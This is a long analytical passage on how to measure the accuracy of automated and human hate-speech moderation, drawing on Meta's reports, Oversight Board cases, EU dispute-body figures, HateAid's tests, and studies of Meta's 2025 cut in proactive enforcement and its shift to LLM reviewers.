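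Meta also relaxed its terrorism rules, replacing the ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification" and allowing more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights (Meta, 2024). This could reduce removals of Arabic posts even if the software did not improve, so a later fall in complaints would not necessarily mean that the dialect system had worked.

In its final update, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, but its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation of what it had promised. Meta decided to stop work on tracking hate speech by target, citing limited resources and other priorities. The Oversight Board had called for a way to do such tracking in its decision on the phrase "From the River to the Sea". Without it, Meta can't tell whether its filter misses more hate speech against one group than against another.

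In late October 2024, ARTICLE 19 and 11 other organisations complained in a letter that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and inadequately moderated hostile speech in Hebrew (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024). Meta's Hebrew classifier had existed for about two years by then, but Meta did not launch dialect routing until November, so the letter is not evidence about that system.

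### Five reviews of one post

The Oversight Board can question Meta about a single decision in more detail than any outside researcher can. Its *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. In November 2021 the account posted ten images of words that people use to insult effeminate men. In the caption, in Arabic and English, the writer explained that they did not condone the insults and wanted to take away their power.

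Within three hours, one user reported the post for nudity and another for sexual solicitation. The moderator who handled the first report left the post up, but a second moderator removed it as hate speech. The writer appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Another user then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again, and a fifth rejected the writer's second appeal. Meta restored the post after one of its employees happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it.

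Three of the five moderators made the wrong decision even though all five were fluent in Arabic, so fluency is evidently not enough to prevent errors. Meta couldn't explain the errors because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. It provided its internal guidance only in English, on the grounds that all moderators could read English. The Board recommended translating the guidance into Modern Standard Arabic.

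The slur list also contributed to the problem. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board asked Meta to explain how it creates, enforces and audits these lists, and Meta now publishes an explanation of how it creates and uses them.

In an earlier case about Indigenous art, the Board made a more useful recommendation for measuring error. It asked Meta to assess its accuracy on posts that fall under the exceptions to its hate speech rule, such as reclaimed slurs and condemnation of abuse. Meta already checked the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement but did not measure these posts separately, and it objected that it had no easy way to find a sample of them. This is a real difficulty, because a filter that could reliably identify these posts would not need to be tested on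 them. But software can easily find posts containing words on Meta's slur lists, and reviewers could label a random sample of those.

### What selected cases can show

Three wrong decisions out of five in one case can't show how often moderators err, because the result is equally compatible with moderators being usually right and with their getting most reclaimed slurs wrong. If each moderator had a 10% chance of misjudging any post, independently of the others, and five reviewed every post, at least three would be wrong on about 9 posts in 1,000. A platform as large as Instagram would produce many such cases even at that error rate. The Board also looks for cases that raise a wider problem.

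The Oversight Board published the five slur cases of June 2026 as summary decisions. Removals that Meta still defended did not qualify for this format (Oversight Board, 2026), so all five were bound to be errors.

Selected cases are better at showing that a particular fault exists and has persisted. In the Arabic case, Meta removed all ten images because of the words in individual ones. It told the Board that Instagram could not remove a single image from a multi-image post (a carousel) and that it had not prioritised a proposed update to its review tool. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* describes a later case involving a political poem from Argentina spread over several images. Moderators assessed only the image that contained slurs and missed the context in the others. The Board recommended that moderators see every image before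 they decide.

Meta removed another carousel, in which a Brazilian user described how older lesbians had hidden their relationships. Two of its nine images contained "sapatão", a slur that many lesbians have reclaimed. In its 2026 decision, quoted by The Advocate, the Board referred to Meta's "repeated errors" in enforcing the exceptions to its rule. Similar mistakes four years apart, in different languages, are good evidence that the problem goes beyond one careless reviewer.

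### Recommendations on automation

The Oversight Board accepts that a platform of Meta's size must use software, but argues that relying on it alone leads to wrongful removals when context matters. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) recommends telling users whether software or a person removed their post and letting them supply context. It also calls on companies to keep testing their systems on the users most at risk, to avoid judging those systems by English results alone, and to give researchers access to data.

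Meta measured the effect of one Board recommendation. A classifier had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The Board asked Meta to make better use of text within images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improved system sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed.

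The case concerned nudity, not hate speech, and the figure does not include how many of the 2,500 posts reviewers then allowed. There is also no count of similar posts that the software still removed by mistake. But the figure does show that a company can identify a type of harmless post, change its filter and count the decisions that change. Meta could publish the same kind of figure for reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse. An improvement of this size would barely change its overall precision on Facebook, which is about 91%.

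### The inquiry into language models

When Meta announced its new AI enforcement systems in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs asked for more evidence about them. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues called for regular audits of the models' actual performance. They also wanted Meta to publish its test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the models fail, and to show how well the models work in different cultures and conflict zones.

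On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLMs to produce guidance for the whole industry. It asked the public how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders might test such a system. It also asked for research on languages with little training data and on posts that combine text with images, audio or video. The Board has yet to publish its conclusions. Its confidential access to Meta's system should help it find faults that outsiders can't see, but readers can check its account of the system's accuracy only if Meta lets it release the figures.

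In its response to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, was less concerned with wrongful removals than with coded hate speech. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the video celebrates the Holocaust without naming its victims. A text-only classifier would receive only the number and the emoji. An LLM that could also interpret the video might recognise the meaning, but it would still have to distinguish the post from one that showed the same video to condemn it.

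## Appeals, dispute bodies and surveys of users

The Oversight Board hears only selected cases, so most people whose posts are removed have to appeal to the platform. In the EU they can also go to an independent dispute body. Platforms and dispute bodies reverse a large share of the decisions they review, but people choose which decisions to challenge, so the share reversed can be very different from the share of all decisions that were wrong.

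### From a notice to an outside ruling

A dispute can begin with a report or a removal. Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of a post they consider illegal, and the platform must tell them what it decided. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post must send the writer a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets both users whose posts were removed and people whose reports were rejected complain to the platform. They have at least six months from the day they learn of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people who face abuse online, points out in *Rights without reach* that software may remove a post by itself, but a platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone.

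Article 21 lets either person take the dispute to any certified outside body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven such bodies by September 2026, all free to users, and that the platform paid whether it won or lost. A body normally has 90 days to decide. Its ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage in the process in good faith.

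The bodies don't all apply the same standard. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, checks whether a platform followed its own rules. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, decides whether content is illegal. Meta bans many lawful insults, so one body could find a removed post legal while another found that it broke Meta's rules.

Many people drop out early in this process. HateAid counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook as a breach of the company's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. It also cites a 2025 evaluation by the organisation das NETTZ, in which users abandoned 27% of reports through the channels for illegal content, often because the choices overwhelmed them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta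 binding on 30 November 2026, including one to make its reporting tool accessible within two clicks. Meta has four months to comply.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The total includes appeals over closed accounts as well as posts, and covers all platform rules, not just those on hate speech. On Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, users filed 15.7 million complaints about closed accounts and 3.7 million about removed posts. The 30% may therefore reflect decisions about accounts more than decisions about posts.

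Meta's EU reports give separate counts for hateful conduct. The table combines first-half 2025 figures for Facebook from Meta and for Instagram from Meta (2025).

| Hateful conduct in the EU | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 923,388 | 1,443,511 |
| Complaints about removals | 197,216 | 217,371 |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 22,804 | 34,975 |
| Complaints as a share of removals | 21% | 15% |
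| Restored posts as a share of complaints | 12% | 16% |
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The percentages are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals.

On both Facebook and Instagram, complaints about removals for hateful conduct succeeded less often than complaints about removals for any other violation that Meta lists for ordinary posts. Across all removed posts, 35% of complaints succeeded on Facebook and 37% on Instagram, compared with 55% and 59% for nudity.

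Meta's hate speech removals may be more accurate than its other removals, but a second review is also less likely to reveal a mistake in them. A reviewer can usually see whether a photo shows a nipple, whereas the second reviewer of a reclaimed slur may know no more about the speakers than the first did. In the Arabic case described earlier, one moderator upheld the writer's appeal and another rejected it. Meta's median time for deciding complaints of every kind was 0.9 hours, which leaves little time to ask someone who knows the dialect.

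Complaints about demotions show how much these counts depend on whether people complain. Facebook received 9,516 complaints about demotions for hateful conduct and lifted 4,358 of the demotions. Instagram demoted more than twice as many posts but received only six complaints. Its users probably did not know about the demotions or could not easily challenge them, since greater accuracy is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

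### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts as hate speech in each of two dialects. Speakers of the first know how to appeal and expect a fair hearing. Speakers of the second have mostly given up on appeals. Reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | First dialect | Second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 40% | 10% |
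| Share of correct removals appealed | 5% | 5% |
| All appeals | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Successful appeals | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Overturn rate | 47% | 33% |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | 10% | 20% |

The platform makes twice as many mistakes in the second dialect, but its overturn rate there is lower. A company that looked for dialect bias by comparing overturn rates would conclude that it treated the first group worse.

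With correct reviewers, the overturn rate depends on the share of removals that were wrong (e), the share of wrongful removals that people appeal (a) and the share of correct removals that people appeal (b):

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

The error rate can be inferred from the overturn rate only if one also knows how often people appeal wrongful removals compared with correct ones. If they appealed both equally often, the overturn rate would equal the error rate. People who know they broke the rules presumably appeal less often, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate.

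After complaints, Meta restored about 2.4% of the content it had removed as hateful conduct from Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Assuming that every restoration corrected a mistake and every justified complaint succeeded, 2.4% of removals were wrong if everyone who wrongly lost a post complained, about 10% if only a quarter did, and about 24% if only a tenth did. Meta does not publish the share who complain.

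Appeal outcomes are an uncertain measure of wrongful removals. Reviewers can reject a justified complaint, in which case the true error rate is higher than appeals suggest. Meta also restores posts when circumstances change, so some restorations may not be corrections of mistakes. A random sample of removals, like the one Meta uses to measure its overall precision, doesn't depend on who appeals because it includes posts whose writers never complained.

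These counts don't separate complaints about software from complaints about reviewers. Software removed about half of the hateful conduct on Facebook and nearly nine-tenths on Instagram, yet the share restored was almost the same. Because Instagram users complained less often about removals, the same share restored could mean a higher error rate there. The similar shares are therefore weak evidence that software and people are about equally accurate.

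### The outside view from Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe is the most useful of the dispute bodies for studying hate speech because it publishes its results by type of violation. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. Hate speech was the most common subject. The table shows the centre's decisions on hate speech in cases where its staff saw the content.

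| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a post as hate speech | 77 | 35 | 45% |
| Left up a post reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |

The rows for individual platforms divide up the 1,433 posts left online.

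The 45% figure shows that platforms remove some posts that an independent reader of their rules would have kept. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The Centre found that the content did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the ruling. The 77 disputes over a year cannot represent everyone who lost posts, since Meta alone removed about 2.4 million pieces of content for hateful conduct in the EU in six months. The Centre doesn't specify how many of the 77 original decisions were made by software.

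The overturn rates of 70% and 45% are also not evidence that platforms miss hate speech more often than they remove harmless posts. Users who want a post restored mostly file disputes on their own, while campaign groups collect examples of hate speech and submit them in batches. Three such groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed, about half of all its reviews of content left online. These groups choose posts that they believe break the rules, so a high overturn rate is to be expected. The Centre still sided with the platforms in about a third of the groups' cases, which suggests that even specialists often disagree about what the rules cover.

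A single batch of disputes can noticeably change the overturn rate. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts connected with a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the posts compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. The Centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decision in every one. If it overturned Meta's decision in another 300, the overturn rate for hate speech left online would rise from 70% to 75% without any change in how platforms moderate.

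Some news coverage of the report misinterprets the 70% figure. GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content* reports that platforms fail to remove 70% of content reported as hate speech. But the Centre reviewed only disputed decisions to leave posts up, so its figure excludes posts that platforms removed after a report. Davies, in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, correctly describes the 70% as the share of reviewed decisions that the Centre overturned, but also describes platforms as "systematically failing" to enforce their rules. The Centre's cases include repeated, obvious failures, but they can't show how common such failures are among all reports.

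Meta's internal figures are very different from the Centre's. When people complained about a rejected report in the first half of 2025, Facebook removed the content in about 10% of cases and Instagram in about 8%, for all rules together. Some of the difference may come from campaign groups selecting stronger cases, and some from platforms repeating their mistakes on appeal. An outside body could measure the second effect by reviewing a random sample of rejected complaints.

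### Default decisions and rulings that platforms ignore

The Centre made most of its decisions without seeing the content. It asks the platform for the material and waits 30 days. If the platform does not provide it, the Centre can use the user's link to a post that is still online, but it usually has nothing to examine if the post was removed or the account suspended. It may then issue a default decision in the user's favour, as it did in 7,378 of 10,285 decisions (72%). In the rest, it upheld the platform 1,193 times and overturned it 1,714 times, an overturn rate of 59%. Counting default decisions as overturns would raise the rate to 88%.

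Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes say they can't find it, or they send only the user's profile text. Some platforms argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. By the end of March 2026, it had reviewed the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes.

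Missing content also affects the figures for removed posts. Of nearly 1,800 decisions about removals under all rules, the Centre saw the post in nearly 600 and overturned 52% of those removals. The share of all the removals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if every unseen removal was correct, to about 84%, if every unseen removal was a mistake. Platforms may have failed to send posts for reasons unrelated to whether the removals were correct, but the published figures don't rule out a difference between the cases they sent and those they did not.

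Even a ruling based on the content may have no effect. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Several of the racist posts about the football match remained online. Platforms do not consistently report whether they follow rulings, so the Centre cannot calculate how many users got their posts back.

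The number of disputes is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions for which it could review the content, up from 59% in the earlier reporting period (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). The rise might reflect worse moderation, but the mix of cases also changed, with fraud and scams becoming the largest source of eligible disputes between April and September. The two reporting periods also overlap by six months.

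Sullivan and colleagues worry that the fee system rewards dispute bodies for handling many cases rather than deciding them well, and they call for empirical research into its effects. A useful test would be to send the same disputes to several bodies and compare their decisions, as researchers already do to measure agreement between annotators.

### Testing the route from start to finish

Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts and comments to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and followed the reports through every stage. Qualified lawyers had checked each post or comment and considered it very likely to be illegal. HateAid then made 134 internal complaints and started 50 proceedings before four dispute bodies.

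Platforms removed 44% of the content after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% to 7.2%. After HateAid had tried all available remedies, 57% of the content was gone. X removed the most, at 74%, and YouTube the least, at 32%.

The share of complaints that succeeded fell from 37.5% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 on Facebook, and from 33% to zero on Instagram. The timing fits Meta's January 2025 policy change. However, HateAid chose different content each year, and the 134 complaints were spread over five platforms and two years, so each comparison relies on few cases. HateAid describes the results as qualitative and unrepresentative.

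The test measured illegal content that platforms missed, which overlaps only partly with hate speech under platform rules. HateAid included insults, defamation and banned political symbols. Several of its examples from Facebook and Instagram were abuse of politicians, and Meta's hateful conduct policy does not protect people based on their politics. So an item left online could be illegal in Germany without violating that policy.

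The outside dispute bodies were slow and inconsistent. Half of the 50 proceedings had no decision after at least 90 days. ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR, in Austria, decided one of 14. User Rights, in Germany, found the content illegal in every case it closed, and platforms removed 73% of the content in its proceedings. HateAid sent only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe because the Centre does not rule on illegality.

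HateAid also suspected that software was deciding complaints. Over the whole test, X handled 88% of complaints in under an hour. In 2024 TikTok processed 76% of complaints in exactly 30 minutes. Identical times are good evidence of an automated step, though a person could have made the decisions before a system released them at fixed intervals. In 2024 TikTok also gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of reported illegal comments disguised with emojis or unusual characters.

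HateAid had lawyers, records of every report and the patience to pursue cases for months. Ordinary users whose jokes between friends are wrongly removed may have none of these, and they are largely absent from the dispute bodies' figures. This is one reason to survey users about removals.

### What users report about removals

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. Conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported losing content or accounts more often than other participants, but they described losing different things.

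Conservative participants reported losing material that platforms had classed as offensive, misinformation, adult content or hate speech, including posts about Covid. Transgender participants often described losing posts about transgender or queer issues, posts that criticised a dominant group, and images that a platform had treated as adult although they followed its rules. Black participants often described losing posts about racism or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that many of the conservatives' removals followed the platforms' rules, while many of the transgender and Black participants' removals were mistakes or fell into grey areas.

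Two groups can lose posts equally often and face very different rates of wrongful removal. Those rates also depend on how one treats grey areas. Under the race-blind rules that Facebook applied before late 2020, an insult to white people or men could violate policy even if the writer was protesting against discrimination. The accounts of Black participants are easier to connect with software errors, since Lee and colleagues found that moderation models disproportionately flagged real posts about experiences of racism.

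Participants described removals from memory, and the researchers could not compare most of those accounts with the platforms' records. People may forget a removal they accepted and remember one that angered them. They may believe that a post followed the rules when it did not, or think it was removed for its subject when the platform objected to an image or a link. They also can't report a demotion they never noticed. These problems could affect the groups differently, particularly if some participants already expected platforms to discriminate against them.

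Differences in how often people post also complicate comparisons between groups, as they did in BSR's comparison of Arabic and Hebrew speakers. People who post more are more likely to have a post removed, even if the filter treats everyone's posts the same. Researchers need to know how much people post, and ideally what they post, before they can attribute a gap in removals to bias.

Self-reports can reveal kinds of harm that a company does not count. A user can explain that a word was a greeting, that an appeal seemed pointless or that a removal made them stop discussing racism. Researchers could supplement self-reports by asking volunteers to share removal notices and the original posts, then having people from the relevant community label the posts. The sample would still depend on who volunteered, but researchers would not have to rely on users' memory of the wording.

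The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, used surveys and interviews to study moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It published the studies in 2024 and 2025, starting with *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*. The people interviewed included content moderators, who see parts of the process that users do not. In the Maghrebi study, moderators said they had to judge posts in Arabic dialects from other countries that they did not fully understand.

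That supports BSR's suspicion about how Meta handled Palestinian posts in 2021, and it comes from people who did this kind of work. It doesn't show how many wrong decisions resulted, and the study came out before Meta launched its system for matching Arabic posts to moderators by dialect. Surveys also miss some errors in languages such as Quechua, for which companies have little training data. A filter may remove harmless posts or miss abuse, and speakers can report a wrongful removal only if they learn that the post is gone.

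## What happened when platforms changed how much they automate

Another way to judge automated moderation is to compare a platform's results before and after it changes how much it automates. These comparisons use real posts and the platform's own filter, but other things usually change at the same time.

### YouTube and Facebook in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic led companies to send many reviewers home, and YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube reported that removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to more than 11 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%.

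Overturn rates depend on who appeals, but people appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so a greater willingness to appeal probably explains little of the rise. Reinstated videos rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%, which is fairly good evidence that precision fell. YouTube had expected this, and said it had accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety to avoid leaving dangerous videos up. The figures combine all of YouTube's rules, so the change for hate speech could have been larger or smaller.

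That November, Facebook described a more cautious division of work. According to Kantor, software often acted on straightforward cases of hate speech, while reviewers handled those that depended on context.

### Comments on either side of a threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compares Facebook comments that received almost the same score from a classifier but fell on different sides of a threshold. This separates the effect of automation from everything else that changes over time. The data covered 412 million public comments in English, posted by American adults between June and August 2022.

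The classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, not hate speech. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the writer if the score passed a higher one. Facebook also blocked writers with one recent earlier violation from posting for a day after a deletion.

Comments just above the deletion threshold should be much like those just below it, so a sudden difference in what happens next is probably an effect of deletion. The threshold did not settle every case, because users could report a lower-scoring comment and other systems could exempt a higher-scoring one. The team therefore used a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity, which adjusts for the exceptions:

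effect of a deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold)

Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 10% to 60% at the threshold, and people just above it have on average 0.06 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the next week than people just below it. One deletion then reduces the number of comments hidden or deleted that week by 0.06/0.5 = 0.12.

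The table gives results for people with no recent violations and for short threads (20 comments or fewer when the deletion happened).

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Writer's comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
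| Later comments hidden or deleted in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |

Part of the first-week improvement came from people writing less. Dividing the figures suggests that Facebook hid or deleted about 18 of every 1,000 comments by people whose comment fell just below the threshold, and about 13 of every 1,000 by people who had a comment deleted. Over 28 days, the drop in commenting was no longer statistically significant, but people still had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted. In short threads, other participants also had fewer comments hidden or deleted. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect anywhere.

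The study measures how often Facebook later acted against the same person or thread, not whether the deletions were correct. Much of that later action came from the same kind of software. If the classifier deletes "I'm going to kill you" from a joke between friends and they stop making such jokes, later interventions fall, just as they would if someone had stopped making real threats. Similarly, if a hate speech filter wrongly flagged words from a dialect, a fall in interventions could mean that its speakers had learned to avoid those words.

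To measure correctness, people would have to label comments on both sides of the threshold. Those labels would be especially useful to a platform considering raising the threshold, because the comments just above the current one are the first it would stop deleting.

### Meta's cut in proactive enforcement

Meta made a much larger change in January 2025. It stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations, relied mainly on user reports to find them, and required more confidence before its remaining filters removed a post. It also loosened its hate speech rules. *How Meta’s new Content Moderation Policies affect Gender-based Violence* notes that the company dropped several rules on immigration and gender, and added an exception allowing allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

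In its first quarterly report of 2025, Meta said it had cut mistakes in half. By the second report, the weekly number in the United States had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Neither report gave the underlying counts.

Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta's automatic removals also fell, from 35 million pieces of content in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Meta removed over 790 million items on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, so Ynetnews' figures must count removals under only some of its rules. These are probably the rules on violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment, the areas in which Meta scaled back its proactive enforcement.

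The number of wrongful removals is the total number of removals multiplied by the share that were wrong, so a platform can reduce it just by removing less. The table applies the fall in automatic removals to an assumed starting precision of 90%, meaning that one in ten removals was wrong.

| | Before | After, same precision | After, 75% fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 35.0 million | 17.2 million | 17.2 million |
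| Precision | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Wrongful removals | 3.5 million | 1.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Correct removals | 31.5 million | 15.5 million | 16.3 million |

With no improvement in precision, mistakes fall by about half. A 75% fall would require better precision as well, but the platform would still give up about 15 million correct removals to avoid 2.6 million wrongful ones. If precision had started at only 60%, the same 75% fall would avoid 10.5 million wrongful removals and give up 7.3 million correct ones. Whether the change was worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how accurate the abandoned removals were, which Meta has not published. (The calculation is only illustrative, because Meta's 75% figure covers the United States and all its rules.)

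User reports, which could in principle have made up for some of the lost removals, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to Ynetnews. Those numbers are so low for Facebook's size that they may refer to removals that followed a report rather than all reports.

### Stable prevalence under different rules

Meta's main evidence that the cut did little harm is that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas throughout 2025. The one exception was graphic content. Changes in automation affected how much of it people saw. In the second quarter, people on Facebook saw more gory and violent posts, which Meta attributed to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. In the last quarter, the prevalence of such posts fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributed to adjustments in proactive detection.

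The exceptions did not include hateful conduct. According to Ynetnews, a company spokesperson told WIRED that hate speech prevalence had remained stable throughout 2025.

The new rules make that claim hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views went to posts that broke the old hate speech rules, and 3 of those 10 went to insults that the new rules allow. If views of all these posts rise by 40%, they account for 14 of every 10,000 views, but only 9.8 of those count as violations under the new rules. Measured prevalence barely changes, from 10 to 9.8, even though people see 40% more of the posts that Meta used to ban.

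The rule change could also raise or lower the number of mistakes. Once Meta allows an insult, removing it becomes a mistake, so a filter trained on the old rules would appear to get worse. But if the new rules allow the kinds of insult that reviewers and software most often misjudged, precision would improve even though neither had become better at judging posts.

### Abuse of members of Congress

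In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Safety Off*, a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. It compared the six months before the policy change with the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports 24,000 abusive comments before the change and 78,000 after.

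The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The last two columns of the table adjust for this increase, using Ynetnews's figures for each category.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Before, per 10,000 comments | After, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
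| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

The number of hateful comments more than quadrupled, while their share of all comments rose by about 70%. Bullying's share did not rise, although bullying was one of the areas where Meta had scaled back its filters. The shares are more useful for judging the filter, but the counts matter more to the politicians, who received all 30,000 hateful comments regardless of how many other comments they got.

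Even the shares could have risen for reasons unrelated to the filter. Meta began recommending more political content around the same time, which probably showed the politicians' posts to more people who disliked them. The earlier period also included a presidential election, and the later one included a change of government.

The study apparently had no comparison platform that kept its policy unchanged. Later work by the same group suggests that one would have helped, because an approaching election may be enough to cause a very large increase in abuse. Threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates increased fivefold on X in the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections, according to Christopher in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, and X had cut back its moderation years earlier.

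CCDH used two LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to label the comments, and manual checks found them about 79% accurate. This figure is probably the share of flagged comments that people agreed were abusive, because if it were the share of all comments labelled correctly, there would be over a million errors in the later period, many times the number of comments flagged. If that share was the same in every category, about 6,000 of the 30,000 comments counted as hate speech were not hateful.

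Such errors would not create a rise if they made up the same share of flags in both periods. They could exaggerate a rise if, after the change, people more often quoted slurs to condemn them, which LLMs often mistake for hate speech. They could also hide part of the rise. If the models wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 comments as hateful in both periods, removing those errors would leave about 4,700 hateful comments before the change and 24,400 after, so the hateful share of comments would roughly double instead of rising by 70%.

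Ynetnews also reports that many of the offensive comments CCDH cited disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its current rules, so the looser rules would not explain why they had stayed up.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, measured a similar increase on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress. The JNS opinion piece *The data makes it undeniable* reports an average of 6.5 antisemitic comments a day before the change and 29.9 after 4 February 2025. Toxic comments of all kinds rose 13-fold, so the antisemitic share of them seems to have fallen by about two-thirds. That looks more like a general rise in hostility than a filter that had stopped catching antisemitism in particular. Meta denies that its policy changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims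 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD and two other campaign groups surveyed more than 7,000 users in 86 countries, focusing on people whom Meta's hate speech rules protect. Respondents reported a sharp rise in hateful content and said they censored themselves more. The survey covers many more kinds of user than the studies of politicians, but it relied on people's memories of how things were before the change, and people upset by the new policy may have been more willing to respond.

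The findings about Congress don't necessarily contradict Meta's figures. Thirty thousand comments over six months are far too few to affect an estimate for the whole of Facebook, so hate speech aimed at politicians could have increased greatly while overall prevalence stayed the same. The CCDH study is reasonable evidence that hateful comments became more common on these politicians' posts, but weaker evidence that the cut in automation caused the increase. It did not examine wrongful removals.

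### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta then gave more of the work to software. In May 2025, a few months after cutting its proactive scanning, the company said that LLMs were outperforming people in some policy areas. It was also using them to screen posts it was "highly confident" broke no rule, so that reviewers could focus on other posts, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

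Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Its strongest test result was for adult sexual solicitation, where the new system caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said it compared each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but it published no result for hate speech.

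By June, LLMs had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). The shift could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

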